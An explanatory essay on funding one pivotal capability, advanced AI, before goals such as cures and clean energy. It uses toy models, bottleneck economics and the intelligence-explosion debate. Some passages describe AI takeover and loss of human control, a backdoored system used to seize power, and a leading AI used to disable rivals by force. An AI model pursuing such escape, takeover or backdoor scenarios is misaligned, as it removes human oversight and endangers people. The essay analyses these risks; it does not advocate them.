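# Concentrating effort on one pivotal capability in long-run planning for transformative technology

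## What the strategy is and what it assumes

People who plan for the long-run effects of technology often have to choose between paying for a goal directly and paying first for something that would make the goal easier to reach. Suppose a planner with a large fund wants to cure diseases, provide clean energy and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The planner can divide the money between medical research, energy research and, say, pandemic defences, or put most of it into one capability that should help with all three aims and return to them once it exists. Most people who now recommend the second approach want to concentrate the money on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The founders of the AI company DeepMind, for instance, planned to solve intelligence first and then use it on everything else.

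### Pivotal capabilities, pivotal acts and general-purpose technologies

"Pivotal capability" is a working term for a capability that planners expect to make many other goals much easier to reach. The term has no settled definition. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Issa Rice's personal wiki, lists the difference between a pivotal capability and a pivotal act among the points still to clarify. The entry uses the term more narrowly, saying that skill at proving theorems is "not a pivotal capability" because nobody can see how to perform a pivotal act with it. Under the broader working definition, whether theorem proving qualifies would depend on how many other goals it brought closer.

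A pivotal act is a single use of a capability. The term comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Pivotal act*, a page on the AI theory reference site Arbital, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people usually mean a use of AI that prevents a later catastrophe from AI, such as stopping anyone else from creating a hostile system far more capable than humans. Arbital lists curing cancer among the events that do not qualify, but it is the kind of goal our planner wants a pivotal capability for. A capability could therefore transform medicine, energy and farming without enabling a pivotal act.

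Arbital's definition is deliberately narrow, to exclude the argument that a project bears on the fate of the world because it would advance mathematics and mathematics helps with AI safety. Such a project is only one of many contributions, and their total would be nearly as large without it. "Pivotal capability" could be stretched in the same way, since primary schools, roads and cheap steel all make many goals easier to reach. For the term to distinguish some capabilities from others, it has to mean one without which the goals would be much harder to reach, even if all other work continued.

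A general-purpose technology spreads through the economy and belongs to no one in particular, as electricity did. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) traces the concept to the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in 1995 and lists three defining features: the technology is used throughout the economy, improves rapidly, and tends to raise productivity elsewhere by complementing other products and processes. Nuclear power does not qualify despite its large impact, because too few sectors have a use for it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI has all three features, citing applications in medicine, finance, transport, manufacturing and research.

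That is decent evidence that AI is widely useful, but it is little evidence of what the first builder gains. *Engines of Power* (2021) describes how slowly such technologies raise productivity. In its example, factories got the main productivity benefits of electricity only after they had rebuilt their power distribution so that each machine had its own electric motor. A planner who had "finished" electricity early would still have had to wait for factories to rebuild.

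### The five premises

The case for building the capability first rests on five premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Somebody can build the capability.
2. It would serve many goals.
3. Building it first beats working on the goals directly.
4. People can survive the transition to a world that has it.
5. Whoever holds it will use it acceptably.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that direct funding gives each of the planner's three goals a 20% chance of success, or 0.6 goals on average. The capability would raise each chance to 60%, or 1.8 goals on average, but only if it is buildable, broadly useful, survivable and in acceptable hands. If the planner gives each of those four conditions an 80% chance (taking the earlier ones as met), all four hold with probability 0.8⁴, about 0.41, and the average for concentration falls to 0.74 goals, still more than 0.6. At 70% each, the average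 is 0.43 and direct funding does better. The two strategies break even when each condition has about a 76% chance.

The claim that building first is better is the conclusion of this comparison, so it isn't a separate factor. The calculation also overstates the strategy's value because it counts every failure as zero, even though a transition that kills people or leaves them under a tyrant is much worse than wasted money.

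Most of the field's vocabulary belongs to one premise or another. Whether anyone can build the capability depends on what would count as success. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do: one system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment, each as well as a competent professional. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and measures it with adapted human cognitive tests, on a scale from 0 to 100%. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, this standard demands parity across the whole range of abilities, and the systems in the 2025 study did not pass. They did well on knowledge and badly on long-term memory storage. (Those results are for 2025 systems, and newer ones may have a different profile.)

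*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the yardstick for AI because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This dispute probably matters less to planners than to the researchers involved, because a system with a poor memory might still speed up drug discovery, battery chemistry and outbreak detection, while one that passed every test might cost too much to run.

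Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, for example a system that does better research than the leading scientists in every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and treats the prospect of superintelligence as a matter of national security and the balance of power.

A transformative technology, by contrast, is one that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), introduced "transformative AI" in roughly this sense for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and meant it to be more inclusive than AGI or superintelligence. An AI that could only do laboratory research might qualify. Defining a technology by its effects makes the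 definition vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous about how much change is enough.

Bottlenecks weaken the premise that one capability serves many goals. A bottleneck is an input or task that stays slow and so limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI designs a drug in a day but the clinical trial still takes six years, the trial is the bottleneck, and making the AI better at designing drugs barely helps patients.

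Even a broadly useful capability may be the wrong thing to build first. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for instance by funding better detection of engineered viruses before easier ways to make them. A planner who favors this approach may accept every claim about AI's power and still want another technology to come first.

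Whether people survive the transition depends partly on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, an aligned household robot told to tidy a desk would not throw away the owner's tax papers. The speed of AI progress matters too. An intelligence explosion, a possibility the statistician I. J. Good raised in 1965, is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. A system might design a better successor in a year, and that successor might design its own in a month. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level to far superhuman capability. Legislatures would have time to respond during a ten-year takeoff but not during a ten-week one.

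Planners also distinguish state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates the longer a condition lasts. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles on alert adds some chance of an accidental war. Step risk arises once, from going through a transition, such as the first crewed flight of a new rocket. Building AI first is appealing partly because it might end several state risks early, such as the risk of pandemics, while adding only one step risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the step risk is.

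The last premise concerns the holder. A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority sufficient for complete world domination. In *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo adds that this advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. For example, a modern army would have such an advantage if it faced only medieval armies, but it has none against its modern neighbours.

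An actor could hold that advantage and decline to use it, whereas a singleton is an actual state of the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government that could enforce its laws in every country would be an example. A centralised project is much smaller in scope. One organisation does all frontier AGI development in a country or coalition, as would happen if the United States merged its leading AI companies into a single laboratory. Such a project could exist for years without any decisive advantage over other countries.

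### The benefit version and the advantage version

The same description covers two different strategies. In the benefit version, the planner wants the capability because it would be useful for many things, and it does not matter much who else has it. If the aim is to cure diseases, for example, it helps if every hospital and every rival government gets the same AI a month later. In the advantage version, the planner wants to be ahead of everyone else, to prevail over rivals or settle the rules before others can. This also requires a widely useful capability, as well as a lead that is large enough and lasts long enough.

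In a 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson described an unusually pure form of the advantage version (reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). An imaginary firm, UberTool, picks a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. Its staff improve the tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the main results secret until the firm's costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

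Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could be used to make better tools, including better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never claimed his team would take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

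Engelbart was about as right as anyone could be on the benefit version, but this gave his team no lasting lead. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson for AI, putting most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and on how much each win helps with the next. He thought these factors explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's case cannot rule out that a faster improvement loop would let its owner dominate, but it does show that even strong evidence of a tool's value is not evidence that its first owner will dominate. A tool can also give its owner a great advantage without benefiting people more widely, as a secret method for breaking every other government's codes would.

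With AI, the two are easy to confuse because one system might do both jobs. In a paper on international security, OpenAI lists capabilities that accelerate scientific discovery and capabilities that strengthen planning in strategic competition among the most important for statecraft, and expects general models to supply both. There is also an intermediate case. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect national power to come from the full application of AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and defence, perhaps later than some enthusiasts claim. A country could get ahead by using AI well in this way, and having built the best model first might matter little.

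The two versions therefore need different evidence. Faster drug discovery or cheaper software supports the benefit version. Evidence for the advantage version has to show how long rivals take to copy a result, whether the leader's lead over them grows, and what the leader can do with that lead in the meantime.

### Three doctrines about where AI leads

How sound the strategy looks also depends on what one expects advanced AI to do to the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert statements into the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. These are forecasts, not strategies, but each implies different judgments about the five premises.

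Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to develop superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think AI systems will at some point do most AI research, so human researchers will no longer limit its pace. Shortages of computing power may also ease, because AI can help design and produce better chips. From then on, the better system would improve faster, so even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would use its lead to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and could then stop all other AI programmes by threat or force.

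All of this assumes that the operators keep control of what they have built. For someone who accepts that assumption, only the advantage version is worth discussing, and nearly everything depends on who holds the capability. Victory for one's own country would not settle who that is. Amadori and colleagues note that whoever controls the system inside the winning state, including an engineer who has planted a backdoor, could use it to seize power there.

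Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and the power, but expect humanity to lose control. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that nobody can correct a misaligned superintelligence once it is running. Humanity could lose control in a sudden takeover or by gradually handing decisions to systems that people can no longer do without. On this view, the strategy fails because its premise about surviving the transition is false, and building the capability only brings that failure closer. A planner who holds this view would prioritize alignment, or an enforced halt, over the capability itself.

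The replacement camp expects AI to take over some or most human work but to leave separate states and a recognisable economy in place. Many in this camp also expect slower progress. On their view, the benefit version of the strategy is still viable, but as a large, fairly ordinary investment that has to compete with medical and energy research on cost. Countries may still want to keep up for the usual economic and strategic reasons, but no lead would let one of them subdue the rest. The concern about whoever holds the capability becomes one about wealth. Amadori and colleagues cite Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse", the idea that, like a state that lives off oil, a government or company that can rent AI workers depends less on its people and has less reason to educate them or respect their freedoms.

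The taxonomy is useful for telling these positions apart but much less useful for judging how common they are. It was written by people at ControlAI and Conjecture who hold one of the positions they classify, and the paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination to curb the risks. The paper claims that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think an unaligned one would be uncontrollable, but it supports this with quotations from two writers and no survey. It acknowledges that the groups overlap, and it cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in all three: for his hope that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, for his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, and for an essay on AI that speeds up science and takes over most jobs.

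A planner might expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with many countries and companies holding it and none of them dominant. This is the view that best suits the benefit version, but it fits the scheme badly. It involves more upheaval than the replacement doctrine allows for, with neither a victor nor a loss of control.

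## How one capability could serve many goals, and what limits it

A single invention can help with goals as different as curing diseases and supplying clean energy only if those goals have a need in common. People who believe in a pivotal capability usually think that need is research. A machine that could do research could work on any of these goals, and also on improving itself.

### Good's argument

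The classic version is I. J. Good's. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers often date to 1965, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". People who quote the paper almost always leave that sentence out, as an article on Gizmodo points out. The passage they do quote, which Vernor Vinge reproduced in *Technological Singularity*, goes step by step:

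1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

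Good also thought that somebody would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that mistake about timing does not refute his inference.

The first three steps are fairly safe. If people designed the machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their design, unless that design was already close to the best possible. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, the successor designs one that is 25% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good said, but none reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. For an explosion, the improvements also have to stay large enough and arrive quickly enough.

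The fifth step also has a gap, because Good defined his machine by its intellectual activities, while invention also takes physical work and waiting, such as growing cells, building pilot plants and seeing whether patients get better. The docility proviso is odd too, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. People would have to trust that explanation before they could check it, so some alignment work has to come first.

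Good argues in five steps that the machine would be enormously useful, but none of the steps supports the stronger claim in his opening sentence, that survival depends on building it early. To support that claim, he would need to identify a threat the machine could remove, give some reason to think people could not remove it themselves, and estimate how much danger the machine would add.

### Automating research

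*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the argument its modern form. The argument requires AI systems that can do nearly all the thinking that researchers do, but not a machine that surpasses everybody at everything. The paper then compares growth rates.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. "Effective" training compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, grows by an estimated tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running finished models grows by an estimated 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives AI research effort that grows 25-fold a year. That is 600 times faster than human research effort when measured in percentages (2,400% against 4%), or about 80 times as fast when measured in doublings. So once the two kinds of effort are equal, AI does nearly all the research within a year or two,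 even if its growth then slows a great deal.

How much research effort would it take to get a hundred years of technological progress in ten? MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

(research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

Both exponents represent diminishing returns. The first means that doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 68%, since people duplicate each other's work. The second means that ideas get harder to find, so once technology has doubled, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the earlier growth rate. To make technology grow ten times as fast for ten years, effort has to jump about 21-fold at once and then rise by 40% a year to make up for the harder ideas, a total increase of about 600-fold.

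In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own development. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. The same formula then gives more than three hundred years of progress.

This argument treats research as if it were only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and list physical labour, laboratory equipment and experiments that must be done one after another among the things that would slow research down. In a footnote they try a less favourable formula, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. The ten-million-fold rise in research effort then makes technology grow by nearly 20% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires about 15% a year, but the 20% figure does not yet allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede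 that the case is no longer clear.

Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so the world might still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is reasonable as a claim about technology in general, but it doesn't help our planner much. The planner wanted cures, clean energy and protection from catastrophe, and a century of progress in mathematics doesn't directly provide any of them. The planner therefore has to estimate the multiplier separately for each goal.

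### A model of building first

A small model shows how large the multiplier has to be. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. The planner has T years. Direct work produces one unit of output a year, so it yields T. Building the capability first takes t years, during which the planner produces nothing else. After that there are three possibilities:

- with probability p the capability works and multiplies yearly output by m;
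- with probability q it ends in catastrophe and output is zero from then on;
- with probability 1 − p − q it changes nothing, and the planner goes back to one unit a year.

The expected output of building first is therefore

(T − t) × (pm + 1 − p − q)

In an example with 30 years available, building the capability takes 10 years. It has a 50% chance of success, which multiplies the value of each later year's work by 4, and a 10% chance of catastrophe, which reduces that value to zero. In the other 40% of cases, later work has its normal value. Building first therefore has an expected value of 20 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.4) = 48 years of direct work, compared with 30 for doing direct work from the start. The two options are equal when the multiplier is 2.2.

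The result holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the project. With a multiplier of 4, building first is still better if the chance of success is anything above 20% (with the chance of catastrophe held at 10%), or if the work takes 17 years. Extending the horizon from 30 years to 100 lowers the break-even multiplier to about 1.4, which is one reason the strategy appeals to people who plan for the very long run.

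Building first also beats direct work in the model when catastrophe is much more likely, and here the model is plainly wrong. If q is 50%, so that success and catastrophe are the only outcomes, building first still yields 40, but nobody should accept an even chance of catastrophe for that. The model goes wrong because it counts a catastrophe only as zero output, as the earlier calculation with the five premises did. If a catastrophe also destroys the equivalent of L years of direct work, then with the original 10% chance, building first yields 48 − 0.1L, which is worse than direct work when L is more than 180. A loss of 180 years of one planner's output seems a very low estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

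The model also assumes that every goal can wait ten years, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will come before there is any aligned superintelligence to help with them. It further assumes that the capability will exist only if the planner builds it. If somebody else will build it in ten years anyway, with the same chance of success, the planner can do direct work in the meantime and then use the result, for a total of 10 + 48 = 58. Funding the capability is then valuable only to the extent that it changes the date or the odds.

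### What a bottleneck does to the multiplier

The multiplier m covers everything from the first idea to the finished cure, so it can be much smaller than the speed-up of any one step. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity production function, which Aghion, Jones and Jones applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Output depends on several tasks, and a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With weights w that add up to one,

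Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one the tasks are complements: a shortage of one holds everything back, however plentiful the other becomes. With two equally weighted tasks and σ = ½, the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

Let x₁ be drug design and x₂ be drug testing, both starting at 1. If AI makes design ten times as fast, output rises to 1.82. If it makes design a hundred times as fast, output rises to 1.98, and with unlimited speed it reaches 2. The gain depends heavily on σ, as the figures for the same speed-ups under other assumptions show.

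| Speed-up of the first task | Complements (σ = ½) | Intermediate case (σ = 1) | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With m = 2, the build-first model yields 20 × (1 + 0.4) = 28, less than the 30 from direct work. The planner in this example would do better not to build the capability, even though it designs drugs instantly and for free.

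In the complements version, the overall speedup is at most one divided by the weight of the slow task. That weight must be below about 45% to reach the break-even multiplier of 2.2, and below 25% to reach 4. So the planner should ask how much of the work on each goal AI would not speed up. That share is bound to differ between goals such as proving theorems and vaccinating a country.

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2017 model, has since made such "weak links" the centre of his work on AI. His example in *AI and Our Economic Future* is the desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s but hasn't made its owner 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), adds that weak links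 may speed up the risks even while they slow the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could leave most of medicine waiting on trials and also help an attacker hack a virology laboratory. In the build-first model, the same technology could have a small m and a large q.

### How long bottlenecks last

The obvious reply is that a bottleneck is only a task that nobody has automated yet. There is a good historical case for this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divided American productivity growth since 1950 into its sources and asked what would have happened if machines had gone on improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. About 87% of the growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the gain, in other words, came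 from moving one task after another from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. (To find out which tasks firms had automated in which years, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.)

Even when a task can't be dropped, how it is done can change. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have gone from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs to satellite-guided tractors. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine could expect drug testing to change in a similar way, with simulations or quicker biological markers replacing part of a trial.

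People can also move to the slow task. In the two-task example, suppose that half the staff did design and half did testing. If design no longer needs anyone, all of them can test, and if testing speeds up in proportion, x₂ becomes 2 and output becomes 4. That is the multiplier in the first version of the build-first model, so building first wins again, by 48 to 30. Extra staff help if testing was slow because there were too few people, but they help very little if it was slow because a trial has to wait five years to see whether patients survive.

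In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, automation leads to more automation in this way, because automating tasks yields ideas that are used to automate more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth still only reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links have gone. Jones and Tonetti warn in their draft that the numbers may change. The warning deserves attention because Coey's (2026) *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written less than three weeks before that draft, cited the paper for a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

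Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario has 13%. Much of the gap comes from different expectations about when machines will take over most tasks, and the history of automation is little help in estimating that date if AI breaks with the historical pattern.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei took an optimistic view of the same problem in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much an extra worker or field adds to output when everything else stays the same, and he proposed asking this about extra intelligence. He listed several limits on how much it helps, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around most of these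 in time, and guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In the complements formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the slow part of biology carries at most a tenth of the weight. That is a strong claim about biology, and Amodei has a commercial interest in it because his company sells AI. His question is still useful because the answer differs for each goal.

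Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead see adoption as the slow part. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of an AI method from the building of products on it and from their adoption, and argues that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. It would probably take decades, and longest where mistakes are dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example of this kind of delay. Even in a pandemic, with everybody trying to hurry, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the results of the final trial came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

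Survey evidence so far is mostly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this quickly, so their reports of past effects are better evidence than their forecasts.

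### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

So far the multiplier has been a fixed number. If AI improves AI, the multiplier could keep rising after the planner stops building, and a bottleneck that limits progress in the first year might no longer do so in the third. This is the point of Good's fourth step, and people still disagree about it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis's supporters have not adequately defended it. They need the growth of intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth that is fast by ordinary standards would not be enough. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and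 then becomes infinite. Thorstad compares such models with a 1960 projection in which world population growth kept accelerating until the population became infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

He also has evidence that ideas get harder to find. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

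But the chip example also supports the case for an explosion. Chips kept improving on schedule throughout those years because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. Harder ideas stop progress only if effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and people who expect an explosion think AI will supply that growth. So the disagreement is about whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to achieve the next, harder one.

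Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that one can try to measure. Progress in AI keeps accelerating by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model;
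- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

They take the first number to be 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They take the third to be 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make the company's research at least 15% or so more productive.

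Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that their work had sped up about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The product of the three numbers is then roughly 0.6, so AI progress would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

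The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. The threshold is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one of the other estimates they collect is tenfold. Using that estimate and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9% a point, so an explosion would already be possible. Using another of their sources, in which efficiency at the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. Perhaps the safest reading, which is also what Cunningham and colleagues conclude, is that the loop was probably too weak for an explosion in September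 2026 and was getting stronger.

Other recent models leave about as much uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calibrates separate conditions for efficiency and capability. It finds the efficiency condition harder to meet, but the 95% intervals are wide enough that both could fail. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI progress. This number exceeds one when each improvement leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle. AI development can pass that threshold before any acceleration shows, and rapid progress can also occur without passing it, so a run of high benchmark scores is weak evidence either way.

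AI research has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments limit AI research as trials limit medicine, a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers. Some algorithmic improvements may also help only on larger training runs, in which case AI progress would stall without more chips.

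Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, looks at how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Many models treat improvement as continuous, and in those models, growth faster than exponential usually reaches infinity at a finite time. Real improvement comes in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test the next system. Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

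He uses a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, and speed becomes infinite after four. If no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long, speed never becomes infinite. The forecast is still almost as alarming, because after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they get 16 times faster every year.

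Ord thinks growth will probably follow roughly this pattern, speeding up while AI takes over the work from people, settling at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and flattening out as it nears some ceiling. The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence, and might come from the type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available data. He also points out that several of the economic models describe an explosion of labour, with more and more copies of an AI that works about as well as a human researcher, but leave out any improvement in how well the AI thinks.

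Thorstad and Ord disagree less than one might expect. Thorstad denies that there is good evidence for sustained growth through many orders of magnitude, and Ord thinks growth will most likely stop at a ceiling, whose height he does not claim to know. Neither position makes much difference to the planner, because the build-first model needed a multiplier of only 2.2, which nobody would define as an explosion. An explosion matters more for the advantage version.

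The more serious difficulty for the benefit version is that an explosion might improve the wrong capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop can run even if only the narrow ones improve. AI could quickly get very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer at once, such as making code run faster, while learning little about running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose results are hard to score cleanly.

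Narrow progress could still help in other areas. A system that searches for better training methods might find one that lets AI learn on the job from a few examples, which would be useful nearly everywhere. The benefit version of the strategy depends on such discoveries, which are hard to forecast.

### Evidence from science, software and AI research

AlphaFold is the standard example of AI removing a scientific bottleneck. Google DeepMind's system predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year.

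The same footnote explains why new drugs did not arrive 80 times as fast. AlphaFold mainly gives a protein's final shape, while laboratory methods also allow a closer look at the molecules that attach to the protein and at other properties that decide whether a drug works. Drugs must then go through human trials, which MacAskill and Moorhouse name as something that extra thinking can't easily speed up. If finding the shape were a twentieth of the work of developing a drug (an invented share), doing it instantly would speed up development by about 5%. This may understate the benefit, since knowing the shapes lets researchers try drugs they would never have considered, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest benefits to come later. Even so, a prediction of AlphaFold's effect on medicine based on its effect on protein structures would have been far too high.

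Mathematics should be the easiest case, because it consists almost entirely of thinking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. For those, readers mostly need to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Outside mathematicians have barely had time to read any of them. If the results hold up, the model greatly multiplies how much mathematics can be produced. The slow task is now reading the results and deciding which ones matter.

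Software sits somewhere between the two. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match. The complements formula would give about the same rise in releases if writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. On that share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and developers may have had no reason to release more often. The downloads matter more for our planner, because if the goal is software that people use, the multiplier in this study was close to one.

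AI companies have the strongest reasons to automate their own research, and they report the largest changes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two statements are consistent, because even if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, the complements formula would give a speed-up of about 1.35.

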